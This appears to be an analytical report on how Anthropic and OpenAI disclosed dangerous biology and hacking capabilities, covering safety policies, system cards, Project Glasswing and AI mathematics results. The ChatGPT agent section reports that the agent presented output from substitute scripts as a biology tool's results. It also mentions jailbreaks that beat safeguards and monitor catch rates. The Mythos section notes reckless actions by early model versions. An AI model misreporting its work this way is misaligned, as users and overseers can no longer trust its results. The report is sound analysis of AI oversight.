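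A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024, which had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. That reply was incomplete, because Anthropic recorded the decision to drop the promise in a changelog entry dated 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Opus 4. Anthropic argued there that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels, and that it made more sense to review all the thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards.

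The argument is sensible, but Anthropic did little to draw attention to the change. On its public web page for policy revisions, it described the March update as minor and mentioned the new commitment to review the thresholds, but not the promise that this commitment replaced. To find out about the replacement, readers had to open the policy itself and turn to the end.

The second complaint was about theft by insiders. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded any employee who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Critics pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees this covered. They added that a criminal gang would probably break in by taking over such an employee's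 account, so a company not secure against these employees might not be secure against the gang either.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It reasoned that the danger from amateurs depends on many people getting an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to make that happen. It also said that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees added little to the risk. This reasoning is plausible for biological weapons. Critics replied that stolen weights could spread widely, and that as models became more valuable, thieves would have other reasons to want the weights.

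The timing raised a more serious suspicion, that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. No public evidence shows this. The company may have met the old standard all along, or used temporary measures, which its policy allowed. Outsiders would need to know when Anthropic reached that conclusion and what security it had in place then to settle the matter.

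Under the rules in force on 22 May, Anthropic seems to have done what it promised, though it had rewritten two of those rules in the previous eight weeks. The board had to approve such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee the company, but nobody outside the company's own structures had a say.

### Opus 4 and its successors

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It does not appear to have published a final conclusion.

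ASL-3 soon became normal for Anthropic's stronger models. The company applied it to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, but kept the small Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October, at ASL-2. As more models received the ASL-3 label, the public could learn less from it about any particular model than it could in May.

Anthropic later had similar difficulty ruling out another dangerous capability, doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that the judgement was becoming "increasingly difficult" and "more subjective than we would like". This time it did not treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work, as it had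 promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, called this the most significant update so far.

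## How did OpenAI announce High capability in biology?

OpenAI warned in February, April and June 2025 that its models would soon reach the High level in biology. On 17 July, 29 days after the June warning, it released ChatGPT agent. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High, though it had not established that the model could do what that level describes.

### What does High mean?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability in each area the company tracks. For High in biology, OpenAI considers only the help a model gives novices with known threats, and compares it with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The next level, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could take a biological threat from design to production without human help.

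A High model needs safeguards against misuse before it is released, as well as better protection against theft. OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until the company has specified adequate protections. A forecast that models will reach High therefore implies that OpenAI will have to spend money and time on safeguards.

### From system cards to a blog post

OpenAI first warned on 25 February 2025, in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), that its models were "on the cusp" of High capability in biology and that it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future". Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI rated the tool Medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

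The evidence at that point was mixed. A version of deep research without safety training scored 62% on a virology test, and all the models scored higher on it than the average human. On a harder test, which asked models to explain in their own words what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, the best model scored 28%, while the median PhD scientist scored 42%.

OpenAI put this warning on page 17 of the card and repeated it almost word for word in April, in the system card for o3. On 18 June it finally gave the subject its own blog post, which said that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High. The post gave the public three main things:

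- a forecast, which OpenAI tied to the High level in its framework
- a plan for safeguards, which included training models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions, monitoring all products that used its frontier models, banning abusers, and paying experts to attack the defences
- notice of a biodefense summit in July for selected government researchers and nonprofits.

OpenAI did not name the model it had in mind, give a date or publish any test results. It acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people make biological weapons.

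Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was slightly more specific in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, saying he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High capability. This description fit ChatGPT agent well, since it belongs to the same family as o3, but it could also have fit almost any reasoning model OpenAI released over the following years.

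OpenAI defined High only in a footnote to the post. The definition assumes that the user has some relevant training, and the highest tier is Critical. Some press coverage got this wrong. The summary at the top of *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* (Nolan, 2025), in Fortune, said that the models might enable people with no scientific background to make dangerous agents, and called High the company's "highest risk tier".

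### The tests of ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with a tool that operates a web browser, so it could find information and act on it. OpenAI published the agent's test results in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on the day of release. For several of the tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the agent that it had trained to answer even dangerous requests.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
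|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of creating a threat | Above 20% on every stage | o3 also scored above 20% on every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | No better than earlier models | All models beat the human average of 40% |
| Explaining errors in laboratory procedures (108 questions) | Best of the models tested | Below the median PhD scientist, at 42% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | All models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile |
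| Very hard biology questions that need literature searches (10 questions) | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 correct |

None of these results is a large jump. OpenAI argued that each recent improvement might look minor, but that several together could bring a model to the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, but it does not explain why OpenAI drew the line between o3 and ChatGPT agent. In April, OpenAI had reported that a helpful-only o3 scored 43% on the laboratory-procedure test, just above the median scientist, and had still placed o3 below High. It later lowered that score after removing more questions or answers that the model might have found online.

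The outside testers reached somewhat different conclusions. Eight staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that ChatGPT agent was about as good as o3 on tasks that needed little searching. It did better when it had to combine many sources, and they thought this gave it some new abilities that would be especially useful to a malicious user. Their evidence was thin, partly because they had picked ten hard biology questions that o3 usually failed and that searching would help answer. During two other tests, the agent's behaviour apparently changed, and it began to answer after a single short step of reasoning and scored below o3. In another task, the agent could not run a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

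OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, while beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the model's errors could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings fit poorly with the definition of High, which is about novices, although the experts also worried about a resourceful novice who persisted.

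A third group, from the firm Signature Science, found that the model did not significantly help with designing new and feasible threats. This is compatible with SecureBio's findings, because the High level concerns known threats, while new ones matter for the Critical level. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities.

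The most important missing test was a trial of novices using the model without its safeguards. OpenAI did give people with no background in biology hour-long quizzes about producing two dangerous agents. Average scores were 45% without ChatGPT agent and 51% with it on one quiz, and 38% without it and 37% with it on the other. But participants used the product with its safeguards switched on, so the result is weak evidence of what the underlying model could do. OpenAI had also designed the study to detect only a large effect. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which removed the safeguards, came much closer to measuring the capability that this kind of threshold describes.

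### "Has reached" and "is treated as having reached"

OpenAI wrote of ChatGPT agent that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability", although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had been in much the same position with Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI applies the same safeguards whether a model has reached High or is only being treated as High. However, further tests could disprove a statement that a model has reached High. A statement that OpenAI is treating a model as High reports a company decision, which outsiders can criticise as too cautious or too late but cannot disprove by testing the model.

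Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, made the distinction between a precaution and a proven danger harder to follow. He wrote that the risk was "very real" but also that the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. Both statements can be true, since a danger can be worth guarding against before it is proven. But *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) stated that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and only later explained that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence.

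The distinction also makes it hard to judge the accuracy of OpenAI's June forecast that its models would reach High. If the forecast meant that a model would demonstrably have the capability, ChatGPT agent did not confirm it. If it meant that OpenAI would soon apply the High safeguards, it came true within 29 days, but by OpenAI's own decision. There is no sign that OpenAI applied the safeguards to vindicate its forecast, and it had good reason not to, because they were expensive and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

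The designation changed OpenAI's case for releasing the model. The LessWrong post pointed out that, for the first time, OpenAI was arguing that a system was safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. That argument depended on the safeguards working, and Heidecke had told Axios in June that they would need "near perfection" and that even a standard of one in 100,000 would not be enough. OpenAI reported in the system card that its main monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a test built from borderline cases and earlier failures. The monitor would presumably do better on ordinary traffic, and it was only one of several layers, but OpenAI did not publish an overall failure rate to compare with Heidecke's standard. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI said it had fixed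 all seven, but the institute had not yet tested the updated system.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, rightly praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without waiting for definitive evidence, and for the detail in the system card. OpenAI continued the practice with GPT-5's reasoning model in the *GPT-5 System Card*, and with other recent models in later cards.

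### Who could have used 29 days?

The lead time was 29 days from the June post, 92 days from the April system card and 142 days from the February one. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the announcement lag, because the company has not said when it first suspected that ChatGPT agent might have High capability. OpenAI tests its models throughout training, so it may already have had results for this model when it published the June post.

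The government institutes in Britain and the United States had little need for public notice because OpenAI gave them early access to the system. The people invited to the July summit could prepare, though they still did not know which model was coming. Other AI developers could compare their safeguards with OpenAI's plan.

Public notice matters more to people without private access, such as companies that make DNA to order. In the June post, OpenAI called for stronger screening of those orders and better systems to detect new pathogens early. But a month is very little time to change either, and legislators could do almost nothing in that time. Companies would also have needed to know which steps the new model made easier. OpenAI had good reason not to publish those steps, but it could have shared them privately with the companies concerned.

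The February warning gave people almost five months, enough time to start a review or hire staff. But it appeared in a much less prominent place and was no more specific.

### Did OpenAI repeat the sequence for cybersecurity?

OpenAI followed almost the same steps for hacking. In November 2025, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* described a programming model that was very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, and predicted that models would cross it "in the near future". The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* made the same prediction about the next model in the series.

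OpenAI published a separate warning about cybersecurity on 10 December 2025. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was planning "as though each new model could reach" High. This was a weaker prediction than the June warning about biology, but OpenAI gave more evidence for it. Its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. These scores came from models already on the market, so readers could see the trend but learned nothing about the next model. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) connected the two warnings.

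On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in a system card | 25 February 2025 | November 2025 |
| Separate public warning | 18 June 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| First model treated as High | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 |
| Lead time from the separate warning | 29 days | 57 days |
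| Lead time from the system card | 142 days | Two to three months |

The public warning came almost twice as early for cybersecurity as for biology, and defenders could probably make better use of the time. A software company can fix a flaw in days or weeks, and OpenAI said in December that it planned to offer some open-source projects free use of Aardvark, its tool for finding and fixing flaws. Defences against biological threats usually take much longer to build, so a month's notice was less useful. Biology had the earlier warning if the lead time is counted from the system cards, but those warnings were easier to miss.

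OpenAI explained the second designation more clearly than the first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI used three tests, which it called "canary thresholds", as early indicators. Passing all three did not prove that a model was High, but OpenAI could then no longer rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. It solved 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and succeeded in 90% of its attempts to attack flawed web applications, compared with 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. The web test measures consistency, and the two models differed on it by about one challenge out of 34.

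The outside evidence was again less clear than the High designation. The security firm Irregular tested a nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the model completed none of the firm's most realistic scenarios, which involve multi-stage attacks. An older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, did as well or better in all three of Irregular's other categories, although Irregular ran it in different software. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called High "a conservative deployment posture", which is a fair description of OpenAI's decision.

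Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but the company's own announcement said that it lacked definitive evidence of this. Someone who read only Altman's post would have thought that OpenAI had confirmed the capability.

### Forecasts as a form of disclosure

The main advantage of a forecast is that a company can publish it while it is still building its safeguards and outsiders can still comment on them. A forecast also reveals few trade secrets. OpenAI's June post contained no release date, model name or score that a competitor could have used, which may be one reason the company was willing to publish it.

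The same omissions make it hard to hold a company to its forecast. OpenAI's December warning was even harder to prove wrong than its undated one in June, because a company that plans as though a model could be dangerous is not wrong if the model turns out to be harmless. Anthropic's forecast in February 2025 was easier to check because it concerned the company's next model. OpenAI also changed how it described High capability in cybersecurity. Its December post described it as the ability to break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or to help meaningfully with complex and stealthy intrusions. The framework's test is whether a model removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could help meaningfully with one intrusion without removing those bottlenecks, so it might meet the post's description but not the framework's.

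A vague forecast can still be useful if it leads people to prepare, and OpenAI's forecasts came before real changes in how it released models. But the company could have made them much more informative without revealing its plans. It could have given a probability that it would treat a model as High within six months, and later reported whether it had. It could also have described its three canary thresholds in the December post, so that outsiders could compare them with the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judge how close to High the next model was likely to be.

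## What did Anthropic reveal about Claude Mythos Preview while withholding it?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its staff had already used the model for six weeks, so Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its earlier warnings about biology and hacking, which mostly concerned models that might turn out to be dangerous. But much of Anthropic's evidence consisted of unfixed flaws in other people's software, which it could not publish without helping attackers.

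### The leak of 26 March

The public first heard of the model through an accidental leak. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a draft blog post about the model was in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The store held nearly 3,000 unpublished files. It made uploads public by default, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic blamed human error, closed off the store and confirmed that it was testing a model it considered "a step change".

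The draft already contained the main points of the April announcement. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", that more such models would follow, and that defenders would get access first.

The leak only slightly weakens the claim that Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. After 26 March the company could no longer keep the model's existence secret, and silence about the danger would have looked bad. But the leak did not oblige it to publish test scores, examples or a system card, whatever the law may have required. There is also good evidence that Anthropic meant to announce the model anyway. The draft had headings and a publication date, and on 25 March, the day before the leak, OpenBSD's developers released a fix for a flaw in the operating system that Anthropic later used as its first example. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s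 Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the fix in OpenBSD's public records. Anthropic must therefore have begun warning software developers before Fortune told it about the leak. The leak may still have brought the announcement forward, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

Anthropic's partners had the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced it and were already using it to look for flaws, so at least part of the delay helped protect people.

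### A system card for a model few people could use

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The 244-page card's scores put it well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model, which was then two months old. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026) lists two of these scores. Willison quotes a third result, from an Anthropic blog post about an experiment in which both models tried to turn flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser into working attacks.

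| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench) | 93.9% | 80.8% |
| 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad | 97.6% | 42.3% |
| Working attacks on an old version of Firefox | 181 | 2, in several hundred attempts |

In the card, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far, but also described reckless actions by early versions and problems in its own safety processes that it found after staff began using the model. It judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

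Outsiders cannot check some of the evidence for that last conclusion. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the model's advances, who said that AI had given them little help. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes a passage in which the company called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

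The most widely repeated claim comes from Anthropic's launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), which said the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws, including some in every leading browser and operating system. The card does not include this claim. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that the card's section on hacking gives no count of flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false alarms. The complaint is fair, because the launch post described three flaws, all of them already fixed, and a reader on 7 April could not verify the larger number from those.

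### Checks by human experts

Security researchers usually keep a new flaw private for up to 90 days so that the software's developers can fix it first. Anthropic followed this convention, so it needed other ways to support its count.

Anthropic brought in six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the people who maintain the software. It published the first results on 22 May in a second *Project Glasswing* post (2026). The model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, as high or critical in severity. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were high or critical. At the same rate, the full set would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. By late May, the claim of "thousands" was a plausible extrapolation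 from about 1,100 confirmed cases.

The firms' review was a real check, but Anthropic had chosen the firms. Anthropic's public list gives the firms' severity rating for each finding, but it does not name the software until the time allowed for a fix has run out, so outsiders cannot check a rating before then. The firms also counted a flaw as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it. By 2 November they had reviewed about a sixth of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of those.

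Claude tended to rate the findings as more severe than the software's maintainers did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reported that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings rated by both as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### What does a hash prove?

Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes, which commit it to the details of a finding without revealing them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure.

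1. Anthropic writes up a flaw in a fixed format, with the name of the software, the place in the code and the steps to reproduce the problem.
2. It runs the document through a public formula called SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into a string of 128 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same string, while a text with one comma changed gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to write a second text that gives the same string.
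3. It publishes the string, which is the hash, and keeps the document private.
4. Once the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, it publishes the document. Anyone can then run the formula on the document and compare the result with the hash.

If the two match, Anthropic had exactly that document when it published the hash. This rules out one kind of cheating, in which a company waits for others to report flaws and then says its model found them months earlier.

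A hash does not show whether the document behind it is true. Anthropic could hash a description of a harmless bug, or of a flaw that a person had found, and the string would look no different. Until Anthropic publishes the document, an outsider cannot even tell that it describes a flaw. The hashes of 7 April were therefore not evidence on that day, but they gave readers a way to check the company's claims later.

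Hashes are also a poor way to count flaws. Two write-ups of the same flaw produce unrelated hashes, so outsiders can't spot duplicates. Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, but by then the company had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, together more than a quarter of the total. But Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, so these corrections stay visible.

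Anthropic (2026) warns on its dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date an independent party first saw the hash. A hash also doesn't show that Anthropic was the first to find a flaw. Garrity found 18 published cases in which the maintainers had released a fix before Anthropic reported the problem.

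### Tests by outsiders

The best independent evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model in April on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

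These results support Anthropic's claim to have been ahead of other developers in April. They do not confirm the number of flaws, which AISI did not test. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The April card was therefore out of date within weeks, although the model kept the same name. In July Anthropic reported another ability the card had not covered. The model had helped find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures.

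Software maintainers had mixed experiences. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received five findings that Anthropic considered confirmed, but only one, a low-severity flaw, remained after hours of checking (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

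### Project Glasswing and what it fixed

Anthropic gave selected defenders the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June, including some in power, water and healthcare.

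Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. The public cannot see how many they have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their products without crediting the model. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* gives the early reporting figure for that work.

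| Open-source software | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 75 (high and critical only) | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found, not just those found by Mythos Preview.

Critics use a lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen compared the two counts and found both correct. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. By Anthropic's measure, fixes rose by 208 between September and November, so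 repairs were slow but had not stalled. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its tone but does not make its figures wrong.

The criticism about workload is stronger. Anthropic found flaws much faster than people could check them. In October it launched a scanning service that lets maintainers request findings and sort through them themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg received 45 reports about curl and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment.

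Glasswing made important software safer, but by much less than one would expect from the number of findings. Most of that benefit came from private access, which began before the announcement and could have continued without one. The public warning was for everyone without private access. Anthropic says it prompted many other organisations to check their own code with models already on sale, which is plausible but hard to measure.

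### Was the announcement marketing?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had uncritically repeated Anthropic's claims. He rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Others recalled that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 over dangers that never appeared.

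Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was justified here. He had confirmed that OpenBSD's fix was in code about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers who had recently seen AI-written reports go from nonsense to real findings. Their experience shows that the danger was real but not unique to Mythos Preview, since they were presumably receiving reports from people using ordinary models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, answered the comparison with GPT-2 by arguing that OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what the model might do, whereas Anthropic had found specific flaws that an attacker could have used.

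VulnCheck's best evidence of hype is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. This suggests that the flaws caused little damage, but it is weaker evidence that the model wasn't dangerous, because Anthropic tried to prevent attacks by keeping the flaws private until maintainers had a chance to fix them.

Some sceptics thought cost was the real reason for the restriction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes one who suspected the model was "extremely expensive" and perhaps not much good at anything else. Anthropic did write in the leaked draft that the model was expensive to run, but the model's scores in mathematics and programming suggest it was good at more than cybersecurity.

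Cost probably mattered, but it does not explain the form the restriction took. Anthropic set a price for participants who used up their free credits, at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and it could have charged ordinary customers the same. When it released a model of this class to the public in June, it blocked the hacking abilities and reserved the unblocked version for approved users. It would have had little reason to do that if it were worried only about computing costs. A shortage of computing capacity may still have made it easier to decide against a wide release in April.

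Anthropic's motives are hard to determine, and its warning could have been both sincere and good for business. The warning's accuracy is easier to judge. Anthropic was right that its model was ahead of the others and roughly right about the number of flaws, but it overstated how serious many of them were.

### How much time did the warning buy?

The public had at most about five weeks' warning before a rival sold a comparable model. On 13 May, 36 days after the announcement, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available and that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's first network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April, though the newer version of Mythos Preview did better. AISI thinks cyber attack abilities increasingly arise as a by-product of general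 progress in AI, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, no single company can delay these abilities for long by withholding its own model.

Anthropic seems to have expected its rivals to take longer to catch up. On 2 June it predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but one rival was already selling a comparable model. Sceptics also asked why GPT-5.5 had been released with so much less alarm, a question that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses.

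Anthropic's own public release came on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Anthropic (2026), the system card for that release, describes one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in hacking and biology, while access to Claude Mythos 5 was restricted. A week earlier, the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. The release is compatible with that statement, because blocking a whole area of work is cruder than telling attackers from defenders, but readers of the statement had little reason to expect a release so soon. The US government later issued an export-control directive to suspend access to both models. By 21 August, Anthropic was again widening access to Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos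 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

Anthropic estimated that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so five weeks was enough to fix a particular flaw but not nearly enough to clear the backlog. On 22 May, when GPT-5.5 had been on sale for at least nine days, Anthropic knew of fixes for 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported, and it had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported.

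## What do research results from unreleased models tell the public?

A developer can also reveal what an unreleased model can do by publishing something the model discovered. A new proof shows that the developer has a system able to help produce it, even if the paper discusses only mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published hundreds of such results. The public could see that AI was getting much better at mathematics, but learned far less about the models involved.

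### The Olympiad results of July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants write proofs for six new problems, worth seven points each. OpenAI reported that its general-purpose reasoning model, which was not built only for mathematics, scored 35 out of 42.

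The problems were new, so neither model could have memorised the answers. The contest's own graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs and then published the proofs for anyone to check. OpenAI also said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, which gave the public a rough idea of the time between announcement and release. It did not publish a risk rating for the model.

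### The results of 2026

The 2026 results answered questions that mathematicians had not been able to settle. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the first somewhat famous result came in May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Larger releases followed.

| Result | Date | Model, as described at the time | What came out |
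|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science | August | OpenAI's "internal version of Astra, our next major model" | Manuscripts and machine-checkable proofs |
| 722 manuscripts | October | An unreleased internal OpenAI model | Manuscripts |
| Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | October | OpenAI's AI; an internal Claude model | Proofs, with a machine-checked version |
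| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Claude | A four-page note and machine-checkable code |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, was the clearest announcement of a coming product. In it, OpenAI named the model family and said it would be the company's next major one, so readers learned that OpenAI would soon sell a model much stronger at mathematics.

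The October refutations concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of n true-or-false variables takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent would have to grow in proportion to n for any method. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose title describes a method with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support.

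Anthropic said its internal model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input. Anthropic published the result before the end of the month, so the announcement lag was at most 15 days. Few developers give the discovery date needed to calculate this lag.

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of it on his own website. The name "Claude" covers a family of models, including some that anybody can buy, so readers cannot tell from the name whether Alpöge used an unreleased model or which system card to consult.

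None of the releases in the table was a system card. Somebody worried about biological weapons or hacking could learn from them that the models were improving quickly at difficult reasoning, but would have to guess how much the models could help with either.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts every step, the conclusion follows, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

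Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers those questions for this proof.

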